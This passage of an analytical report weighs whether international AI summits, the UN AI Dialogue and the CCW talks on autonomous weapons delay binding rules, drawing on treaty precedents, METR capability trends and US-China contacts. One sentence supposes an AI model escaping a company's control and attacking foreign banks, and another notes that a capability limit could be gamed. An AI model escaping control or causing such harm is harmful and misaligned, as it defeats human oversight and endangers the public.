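Britain came closer in October 2023. In a speech a week before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He said the government was instead building up its ability to test models, and he announced the safety institute. He was thus presenting one of the summit's main products as an alternative to law. However, his government had already decided against new AI legislation in a policy paper that March, so the institute helped justify the decision but did not cause it. Sunak was also talking about British law and did not ask other countries to refrain from regulating.

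In November 2023, within three weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to replace binding rules for the most general AI models with codes of conduct. All three had AI start-ups to protect, which is enough to explain the request. The EU adopted binding rules anyway.

Chesterman writes that technology firms increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. In August 2024, three months after promising in Seoul to write safety plans, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made such plans compulsory. Google and Meta, which had made the same promise, opposed it too. The bill went beyond the Seoul commitments, notably on liability, and OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government should set the rules. Still, the companies did not want a state to hold them to their promise, which suggests they valued being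 able to change their minds, though it does not show that they signed in order to avoid a law.

These cases support only a weak version of the charge of stalling. The summits gave one host a respectable reason to wait and let companies make a promise that required little of them. A government or company telling legislators to drop a bill because of what it had signed at a summit would be much better evidence.

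### Evidence that would separate the three readings

Researchers could test whether companies used the Seoul commitments as cover for avoiding regulation by reading their letters to legislators in California, New York and Illinois, and their comments on the EU's code of practice. If several signatories cited the commitments as a reason not to legislate, the charge would be much stronger, especially against companies that had not kept them. If the companies argued mainly about costs, liability and which government should be in charge, the summits probably made little difference to the lobbying.

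SaferAI could help to show whether the promises change what companies do without a law behind them. It has kept its scoring method fixed so that it can repeat the scoring, and it scored most of the frameworks before SB 53 took effect. A second round could compare companies that the new laws cover with those they do not. If only the covered companies improved, the improvement would be due to the laws. If the others improved as much, reputation or competition must be having some effect. The comparison should use the change in each company's score, because the covered companies are mostly larger and had more staff to write their original frameworks.

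Switzerland could ask every signatory to report in Geneva on whether it has kept its Seoul commitments, and ask ministers what has happened to their risk thresholds. This would require almost no resources and no new mandate. But a host that mainly wanted investment would have a reason not to ask, because the answers could embarrass its guests.

Governments will go on record about the UN track during the General Assembly's review. Some will probably ask for a Dialogue that can negotiate, or for talks on a treaty. Any government that replies that the existing Dialogue is enough will be using it the way Dimitrov says governments use empty institutions. That government could still defend its answer if the common understandings from May 2027 name specific safety practices that it has already adopted at home.

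## What delay costs when the technology moves fast

The harm from delaying an agreement depends less on a government's motives than on how much changes during the talks and how much of that change governments can still undo. A government that delays for honest reasons can still do serious harm if armies or companies come to depend on the technology in the meantime. Stalling for ten years would do almost no harm if nobody ended up building the weapon under discussion.

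### Too little knowledge, then too little control

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge called this problem the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new and still easy to change, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are visible, people have often built too much around it to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about the dilemma, attributes the loss of control to groups that form around a technology and want to keep it. For an autonomous weapon, these would include its manufacturers, the units trained to use it and the generals whose plans rely on it. Few such groups existed for blinding lasers when governments banned them.

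Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct after finding a mistake. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

Economists see value in waiting for more information when a decision has uncertain results and can't be reversed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, summarises research according to which a company should generally require more than a small expected profit before making an investment it can't reverse. But waiting has this value only if the company has a credible right to decide later. In the CCW, one objection in 2028 could block the decision, so governments that agree to wait may be giving up the chance to decide.

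The economists' argument also depends on which step is harder to reverse. States can leave treaties, as five members of the landmine treaty have just done, and giving up a weapon may be harder once an army has built its tactics around it. If so, the argument supports holding back the weapon rather than the rules, although governments that want to wait usually treat the treaty as the step that is hard to reverse.

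*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Wider use risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. In the model, a company that gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, will tend to move too fast. The policy with the best guaranteed result caps how far the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

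The model includes a regulator that can enforce the cap. No technology forum can enforce one on states, and a government that kept to the cap would worry about rivals that didn't.

### When waiting stops paying

This example uses invented numbers. In 2026 governments are deciding whether to restrict a new armed underwater drone, which has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, leaving it unrestricted will cause 10 points of harm a year, or 100 over ten years. If it is safe, restricting it will lose 6 points of benefit a year, or 60 over ten years. By 2028 governments will know whether it is dangerous.

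If they adopt a permanent restriction now, the expected cost is half of 60, or 30 points. If they never restrict the drone, it is half of 100, or 50. If they wait until 2028, they lose nothing if the drone is safe. If it is dangerous, they suffer two years of harm, worth 20 points, and also pay a cost *C* to scrap the drones that navies have bought and retrain their crews:

Expected cost of waiting = ½ × (20 + *C*)

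This equals 30 when *C* is 40, so waiting stops paying once the cost of change exceeds 40 points.

| Cost of change in 2028 | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of restricting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 30 | Wait |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | No difference |
| 70 | 45 | 30 | Restrict now |

The case for waiting in the first row depends on governments learning whether the drone is safe and being able to act on what they learn. If they learn nothing in two years and restrict the drone anyway, they incur the cost of change even if it is safe. The expected cost then rises from 15 to 44, which is worse than restricting the drone at once. Waiting is also worse if governments do learn the answer but the chance that one state blocks any restriction in 2028 is above about 43 per cent.

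A temporary restriction changes the result more than any of this. If governments restrict the drone now and lift the restriction in 2028 once the drone has proved safe, they risk losing only two years of benefits, for an expected loss of 6 points. Under a consensus rule, however, a state that liked the restriction could block its repeal, so the text would have to make the restriction expire unless members renewed it.

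How much governments learn during a delay depends on how they use it. The seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban ran global trials between their meetings. The CCW's working group will meet for twenty days under its new two-year mandate, but nobody has asked it to test anything. Much of the new knowledge about autonomous weapons will come from armies that use them in war and have good reasons to keep the results secret.

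### Forum calendars and the pace of AI

The AI summits and the UN's AI Dialogue deal with a technology that is changing unusually fast. METR, the organisation that tracks companies' safety frameworks, also times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

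At that rate, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year (12 ÷ 3.6), which multiplies it by roughly 10. Over two years, it doubles about 6.7 times, which multiplies it by roughly 100. The table compares this with the slower rate that METR (2026) found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months.

| Interval | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if it takes 7 months |
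|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit to New Delhi summit | 12 | 10 times | 3 times |
| New Delhi summit to Geneva summit | 16 | 22 times | 5 times |
| CCW drafting mandate | 24 | 100 times | 11 times |
| Time between reviews of the UN cyber forum | 60 | 100,000 times | 380 times |

The time between summits has also grown. The second came about seven months after the first, but Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

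A hundredfold rise from 27 hours would be 2,700 hours, more than a person works in a year. The five-year figure would be about 1,400 years of work. METR could not time anyone on a task that long, so the measure would stop making sense well before then, however capable the models were.

Caution is also warranted because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can usually check, and the people METR times do not know the project beforehand. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did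 improve at this, though, from clearly below the standard a year ago to around it for the newest ones.

Equal multiples in time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, which makes the trend more reliable than the number of hours.

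*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest criticism, comparing an extrapolation of the METR trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives a horizon of about 27 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for its researchers' real work. The horizon depends heavily on the reliability that users need. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, also from OpenAI's data, that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam also finds slower growth in the real work than in the extrapolation, and the growth rate matters more for a forum's calendar than the level does.

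The growth rate could fall if companies run short of chips, electricity or money. It could also rise, as it has before. METR estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with seven months for the long-run trend, and its latest estimate is shorter still. Forecasts based on the long-run trend would have underestimated progress.

Even a correct forecast of the horizon would not show how much harm delay does. A rule that companies must test a model before releasing it can stay the same through many doublings of the horizon, although the tests themselves will need replacing. The horizon is also a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because a drone needs to recognise a vehicle, not complete a week-long software task. What armies have done since the talks began is a more useful guide.

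### Weapons that spread during the talks

When diplomats first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, they disagreed about whether armies would ever build them. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that by March 2026, AI-assisted, partly autonomous weapons had appeared in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, told Le Poidevin, "We will be overtaken by technological developments."

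In an early case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself.

In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to make their drones more autonomous. If a pilot loses the radio link in the last few hundred metres, software can keep the drone on the target the pilot picked. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If she is even roughly right, an army that gave up this software in wartime would miss far more of its targets. A person still chooses the target in most of these attacks, so a treaty might allow them. But once a drone can follow a target on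 its own, letting it choose one may require little more than a software update.

In Gaza the main concern has been software that suggests targets to people. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender doesn't fire anything, so it would probably fall outside the CCW group's description of an autonomous weapon, even if the human check was as brief as the magazine's sources said.

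It is harder to show that use in war hardened governments' positions. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) points out that the reluctant countries are the ones that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as Collingridge would predict. But both resisted a treaty before these weapons were common, so deployment cannot have created their opposition, though it may have made that opposition harder to abandon.

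Votes in the General Assembly are slightly better evidence. Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but abstained on the next one in 2024. All five fear or are fighting Russia, and may have become less willing to limit a weapon they expect to need. They may also have abstained because the 2024 text set up consultations outside the CCW. Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew among states with no such weapons, so the fighting may have made both sides less willing to compromise.

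### Rules that can keep up

People who oppose early rules can also cite the speed of change. If the technology changes every few months, a treaty that takes two years to write and several more to enter into force may regulate something nobody uses any more. The EU had this problem with its AI Act. The first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add them before the law was finished.

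This is a good argument against writing technical details into the main text of a treaty, but a weaker one against having a treaty at all. Negotiators can put lasting duties in the main text and the details in an annex that members can change more easily. For example, the main text might require armies to keep a weapon within limits its operator understands. The annex would list the tests for checking that a weapon meets this requirement, and members would update it as the software changed.

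The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose, so it already covered the Novichok nerve agents when someone used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. But they were not on its lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection until November 2019, when members added them without having to ratify a new treaty. A proposed change to the lists takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If one does, members can decide by a two-thirds vote.

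Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits then bind every party, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state has to ratify.

Both treaties let members outvote an objector, at least on details. The CCW's members amend their protocols by consensus, so an annex to one of them might be no easier to change than the rest of the text. The United States and Russia would be unlikely to accept majority voting on weapons they already own. Negotiators could let a state opt out of an update instead of blocking it for everyone, but the states with the most advanced weapons might opt out of every important update.

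An expiry date would remove obsolete rules without a vote, but it would also give reluctant states a regular chance to let a good rule lapse. Governments tried this at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The ban expired, and by the time they renewed it in 1907, the aeroplane had been invented. Germany and France were among the states that did not sign the renewal.

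## What the precedents predict for AI

Binding international rules on AI will need a forum with a mandate to negotiate them, and at the end of 2026 no worldwide forum has one. The earlier cases give a rough idea of how often discussion leads to such a mandate and how long that takes.

### Eleven sets of talks

The table covers talks that began as discussions. It leaves out the 1995 landmine talks because governments started them to amend an existing protocol. The CCW's November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons does not count as a negotiating mandate here because it omits the word "negotiate" and leaves the legal force of the text open.

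| Talks | Years of discussion before a negotiating mandate | Result | Major powers | Technical product still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, from 1976 | 17 | Treaty in 1996, not in force | Signed, but not all ratified | Monitoring network |
| Ozone, from 1985 | 2 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Joined | None from the early workshops |
| Blinding lasers, from 1989 | 6 | Ban, 1995 | Joined | None |
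| Biological weapons, from 1992 | 2 | Draft protocol, abandoned in 2001 | United States rejected it | None |
| Explosive remnants, from 2001 | 1 | Protocol, 2003 | Joined | None |
| Anti-vehicle mines, from 2001 | None in 5 | No protocol | Divided | None |
| Biological weapons, from 2003 | None in 23 | No protocol so far | Divided | None |
| UN cyber talks, from 2004 | None in 22 | 11 voluntary norms | Endorsed them | Directory of contact points |
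| Cluster munitions, from 2006 | 1 | No CCW protocol; a ban elsewhere in 2008 | Stayed out of the ban | None |
| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | None in 12 | No treaty so far; drafting from 2027, legal force undecided | Agreed to the drafting | None |
| AI summits, from 2023 | None in 3 | Voluntary declarations | Signed some of them | Testing institutes and a scientific report |

Six of the eleven gained a negotiating mandate, and four of those six produced a treaty that the major powers joined or at least signed. Together the cases contain 94 years of discussion, so governments granted a mandate about once every 16 years, or 6 per cent a year. But five of the six mandates came within the first six years:

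- First six years: 5 mandates ÷ 44 years of discussion ≈ 11 per cent a year
- Later years: 1 mandate ÷ 50 years of discussion = 2 per cent a year

The AI summits are three years old, so the higher rate of 11 per cent a year applies to them. Over the two years to the end of 2028, that gives a chance of 1 − 0.89², or about 21 per cent. The same calculation at the lower rate gives 4 per cent for the cyber talks.

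These figures deserve little weight. There are only eleven cases, and five of them took place in the CCW, under one decision rule and with many of the same diplomats. Four of the five cases without a mandate are still running. The sample also consists of cases that people have written about, and counting the obscure expert groups that met twice and disappeared would lower the rates. Small choices about dating also change the results. If the laser talks are dated from Sweden and Switzerland's 1986 proposal instead of the first expert meeting, the early rate falls to 9 per cent and the later one nearly doubles.

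For AI, 21 per cent is almost certainly too high an estimate of the chance of a worldwide mandate to negotiate a treaty on civilian AI by the end of 2028. About 5 per cent seems more reasonable. In the earlier cases, a parent body or a group of treaty members could grant the mandate, but the AI summits have neither. The UN's AI Dialogue has a parent body, the General Assembly, but the Assembly set it up as a forum that does not negotiate. The US government also rejects global governance of AI in principle.

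### How AI differs from the earlier cases

A government that gave up landmines could order its own army to destroy them. But as Chesterman points out, a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about AI, such as when to release a model. He adds that states keep formidable powers over these companies. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its models, which cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). So governments could probably enforce a treaty on companies, but would struggle to write one without relying on the companies to tell them what the models can do.

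The ozone talks are the closest precedent, because private companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals. Negotiations sped up after the largest producer said it would support international limits. The equivalent for AI would be a leading company asking governments for binding limits on its own models.

The stakes are also higher for AI. The CCW clearly succeeded only where armies had to give up little. President Donald Trump said of AI in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). A government that believes this will not accept a limit on its most capable models unless it can see that its rivals are keeping to the same limit. Judging by the precedents, agreements are therefore more likely on narrow subjects that require few concessions, such as warning one another of accidents.

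The United States and China build nearly all the leading AI models, which weakens other states' threat to leave a forum and negotiate a treaty without them. More than a hundred states outside the great powers had landmines to destroy, so a treaty among them achieved something even without the great powers. A treaty on frontier AI that left out both the United States and China would cover very few of the models it was meant to govern.

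### The arms control analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most reject the popular description of AI competition as an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, though they accept that there could be a race in its military uses. Many also doubt that governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and no disaster has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb.

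Researchers disagree about monitoring. Some are sceptical that anyone could verify an AI agreement as well as a nuclear one. Others would have inspectors monitor the computing hardware rather than the software. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. These buildings are therefore easier to find than a fermenter in a vaccine plant. Baker argues that this could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have already handled.

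The hardware approach has limits, which some of its supporters acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder to detect than uranium. Controlling chips will not recover a trained model once somebody has copied it. Inspectors inside a data centre would also need to tell permitted work from prohibited work, since the same machines could do both. Counting chips would therefore be better suited to enforcing a limit on the size of training runs than a rule about how armies use the resulting models.

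In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If AI follows this pattern, China will reject any limit that keeps it behind the United States, and the two governments will bargain seriously only when both feel vulnerable.

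Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare usefully. Hatz replies that a comparison can be valuable without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals thinkable and shows what will not work. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history but not of forecasting from it, because a prediction that AI talks will turn out like nuclear talks is reliable only to the extent that the two are alike. The defence is also hard to disprove, because Hatz counts finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as one of the lessons.

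Chesterman is more pessimistic, arguing that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, though it too followed the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

### Agreements among many states or a few

Large forums are slow to reach agreement. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. The later round also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries does not explain the whole difference in speed.

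A forum's size matters more when it decides by consensus. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal passes 98 per cent of the time with two members (0.99²) and 28 per cent of the time with 128 (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections are not independent, since allies often act together, but adding members still makes an objection more likely.

Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting a large subject across smaller treaties so that powerful states can ratify at least some of them. They also expect long talks where a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or where companies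 know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

The Council of Europe, a regional body, has already written a binding convention on AI and human rights. It opened for signature in 2024, but states need not apply it to national security, and China took no part in the talks.

Small agreements are more vulnerable to disputes between their members. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, with a joint commission to resolve disagreements by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The last of the treaties expired in February 2026.

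### What the United States and China have agreed

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. Hass and his colleague David Edelman have spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts. Edelman says those talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

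Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September, officials held a first AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both points from the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

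In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an AI model escaped from a company's control and attacked foreign banks, officials would need to know within hours whether to call, whom to call and how much to reveal. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for talking regularly before such an incident.

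On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described the rule as covering only "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone choosing a target would fall under the first description but probably not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*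 (2026) quotes no military commitment, only Xi's call to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The same week as the meeting, the American delegation in Geneva was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

So far the contacts have produced a dialogue, a planned channel and an oral understanding that the two governments describe differently. Neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions the November round of the dialogue. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, predicted in July that the talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", which was roughly right. Still, six months is a short time, and restraint by these two governments would matter most.

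The contacts may not last. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think such curbs could strain the truce. Each country is also building a wider group. China has invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation, while the G7 has discussed reserving access to leading American models for "trusted partners".

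### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an AI safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

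The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments by including outside audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies must form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can only check a company against a standard, so the January standards will largely determine whether the audits are useful. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord includes no Chinese company.

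On 30 November, the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could go beyond one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, so a lower score means better prediction. A limit would presumably set the lowest score that companies could reach without further proof of safety.

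Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company might then make a model far better at hacking without changing the model's perplexity much.

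This exchange resembles the early work of the nuclear test seismologists in one way: the two companies are arguing about a measurement that others can repeat. But nobody has yet proposed a number, a body to judge the safeguards or a penalty. Chinese companies would also have to join, and they may suspect that the leading American companies want to preserve the ranking while they are ahead.

### Forum exit or a way to postpone law

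None of these three efforts is forum exit as Canada and Norway practised it. The US–China contacts do the reverse, since they include the two most powerful states but have so far placed few demands on them. The accord and OpenAI's proposal involve no other government.

The accord is the most likely to postpone law, because a future American statute would cover the same companies and many of the same subjects. But it could also be a first step toward law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. The signatories will be helping to build a norm if they ask Congress in 2027 to write the audits into law, and using the accord to avoid legislation if they cite the audits as a reason to drop a bill.

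The United States and China were not close to a treaty, so their contacts cannot delay one. The contacts could still do harm if other governments waited for Washington and Beijing and treated a telephone line between them as enough.

### Predictions to the end of 2028

The three main views of technology forums all predict that the Geneva summit of June 2027 will end with a voluntary declaration, so a voluntary declaration will not count in favour of any of them. They differ on other points:

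| View | Geneva, June 2027 | By the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments use forums to stall | Broad wording, and nobody has to report on the Seoul promises | Opponents of law say that the summits or the UN Dialogue are enough | A leading AI power proposes a text with dates and outside checks |
| Discussion builds norms | The text names specific safety practices, and most Seoul signatories report on theirs | At least two more countries require safety frameworks by law, in similar words | The text is vaguer than Seoul's, or companies weaken their frameworks wherever no law requires them |
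| Binding rules would come too early | Governments agree on joint tests or on categories of incident, but not on a treaty | Opponents of a treaty say what evidence would change their minds | The tests succeed, and the same governments find a new reason to wait |

The United States and China have both signed two of the four summit declarations, so there is about an even chance that both will sign in Geneva. There is perhaps a one in three chance that a text on when to use the incident channel will be published by the end of 2028. This is more likely because it would require little of either government, but it depends on a fragile truce. A binding limit on capability that covers both countries is much less likely, at no more than a few per cent.

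A serious accident could overturn all of these estimates. After Chernobyl, governments quickly turned voluntary guidelines into binding conventions. If an AI disaster occurs, the texts and tests that already exist will probably shape the law that follows.

### Designing a forum that is harder to stall

A deadline forces governments to decide, as the 1995 conference date did for blinding lasers. It can also lead them to cut every disputed passage in the last week, as the CCW's working group did in September 2026. A deadline helps most when the willing states have an alternative ready in case it passes without agreement.

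**A technical task** gives a forum something to produce while political negotiations are stalled. For AI, experts could run the same dangerous-capability tests in several countries or agree on what counts as an incident. Either task would need money and permanent staff, as the seismologists' work did. Reluctant governments can say that negotiations must wait for the results, so the mandate should state that negotiations can proceed without them.

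Majority voting prevents any one state from blocking an agreement, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, but the states that lose the vote may refuse to join. The IAEA's board is a possible compromise. Of its 35 seats, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the rest. A similar board for AI would give the leading countries a large say without giving each one a veto, but countries without AI companies would have good reason to call it unfair.

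**A credible alternative forum** makes it harder for states to refuse to negotiate. Norway's plan for separate talks on cluster munitions helped change the American position in the CCW. However, a second forum divides small delegations, and its members may later block a weaker compromise in the first. The threat of separate talks is less useful for AI because the states willing to join them have few frontier models.

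Under **a reversed default**, the mandate would turn discussion into negotiation on a fixed date unless every member agreed otherwise, much as a World Trade Organization ruling stands unless all members reject it. One reluctant state could then no longer prevent negotiations from starting, though it could still refuse to sign the result. But a government that foresees losing this veto will try to keep the clause out when the mandate is drafted.

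The General Assembly decides by majority, so it could include such a clause when it reviews the AI Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly could ask for agreed categories of AI incident by the end of 2028 and schedule talks on a reporting treaty for 2029 unless members voted to cancel them. The United States could not veto the clause, but it could stay out of the treaty, which would then lack reports from the country with the most leading AI companies.
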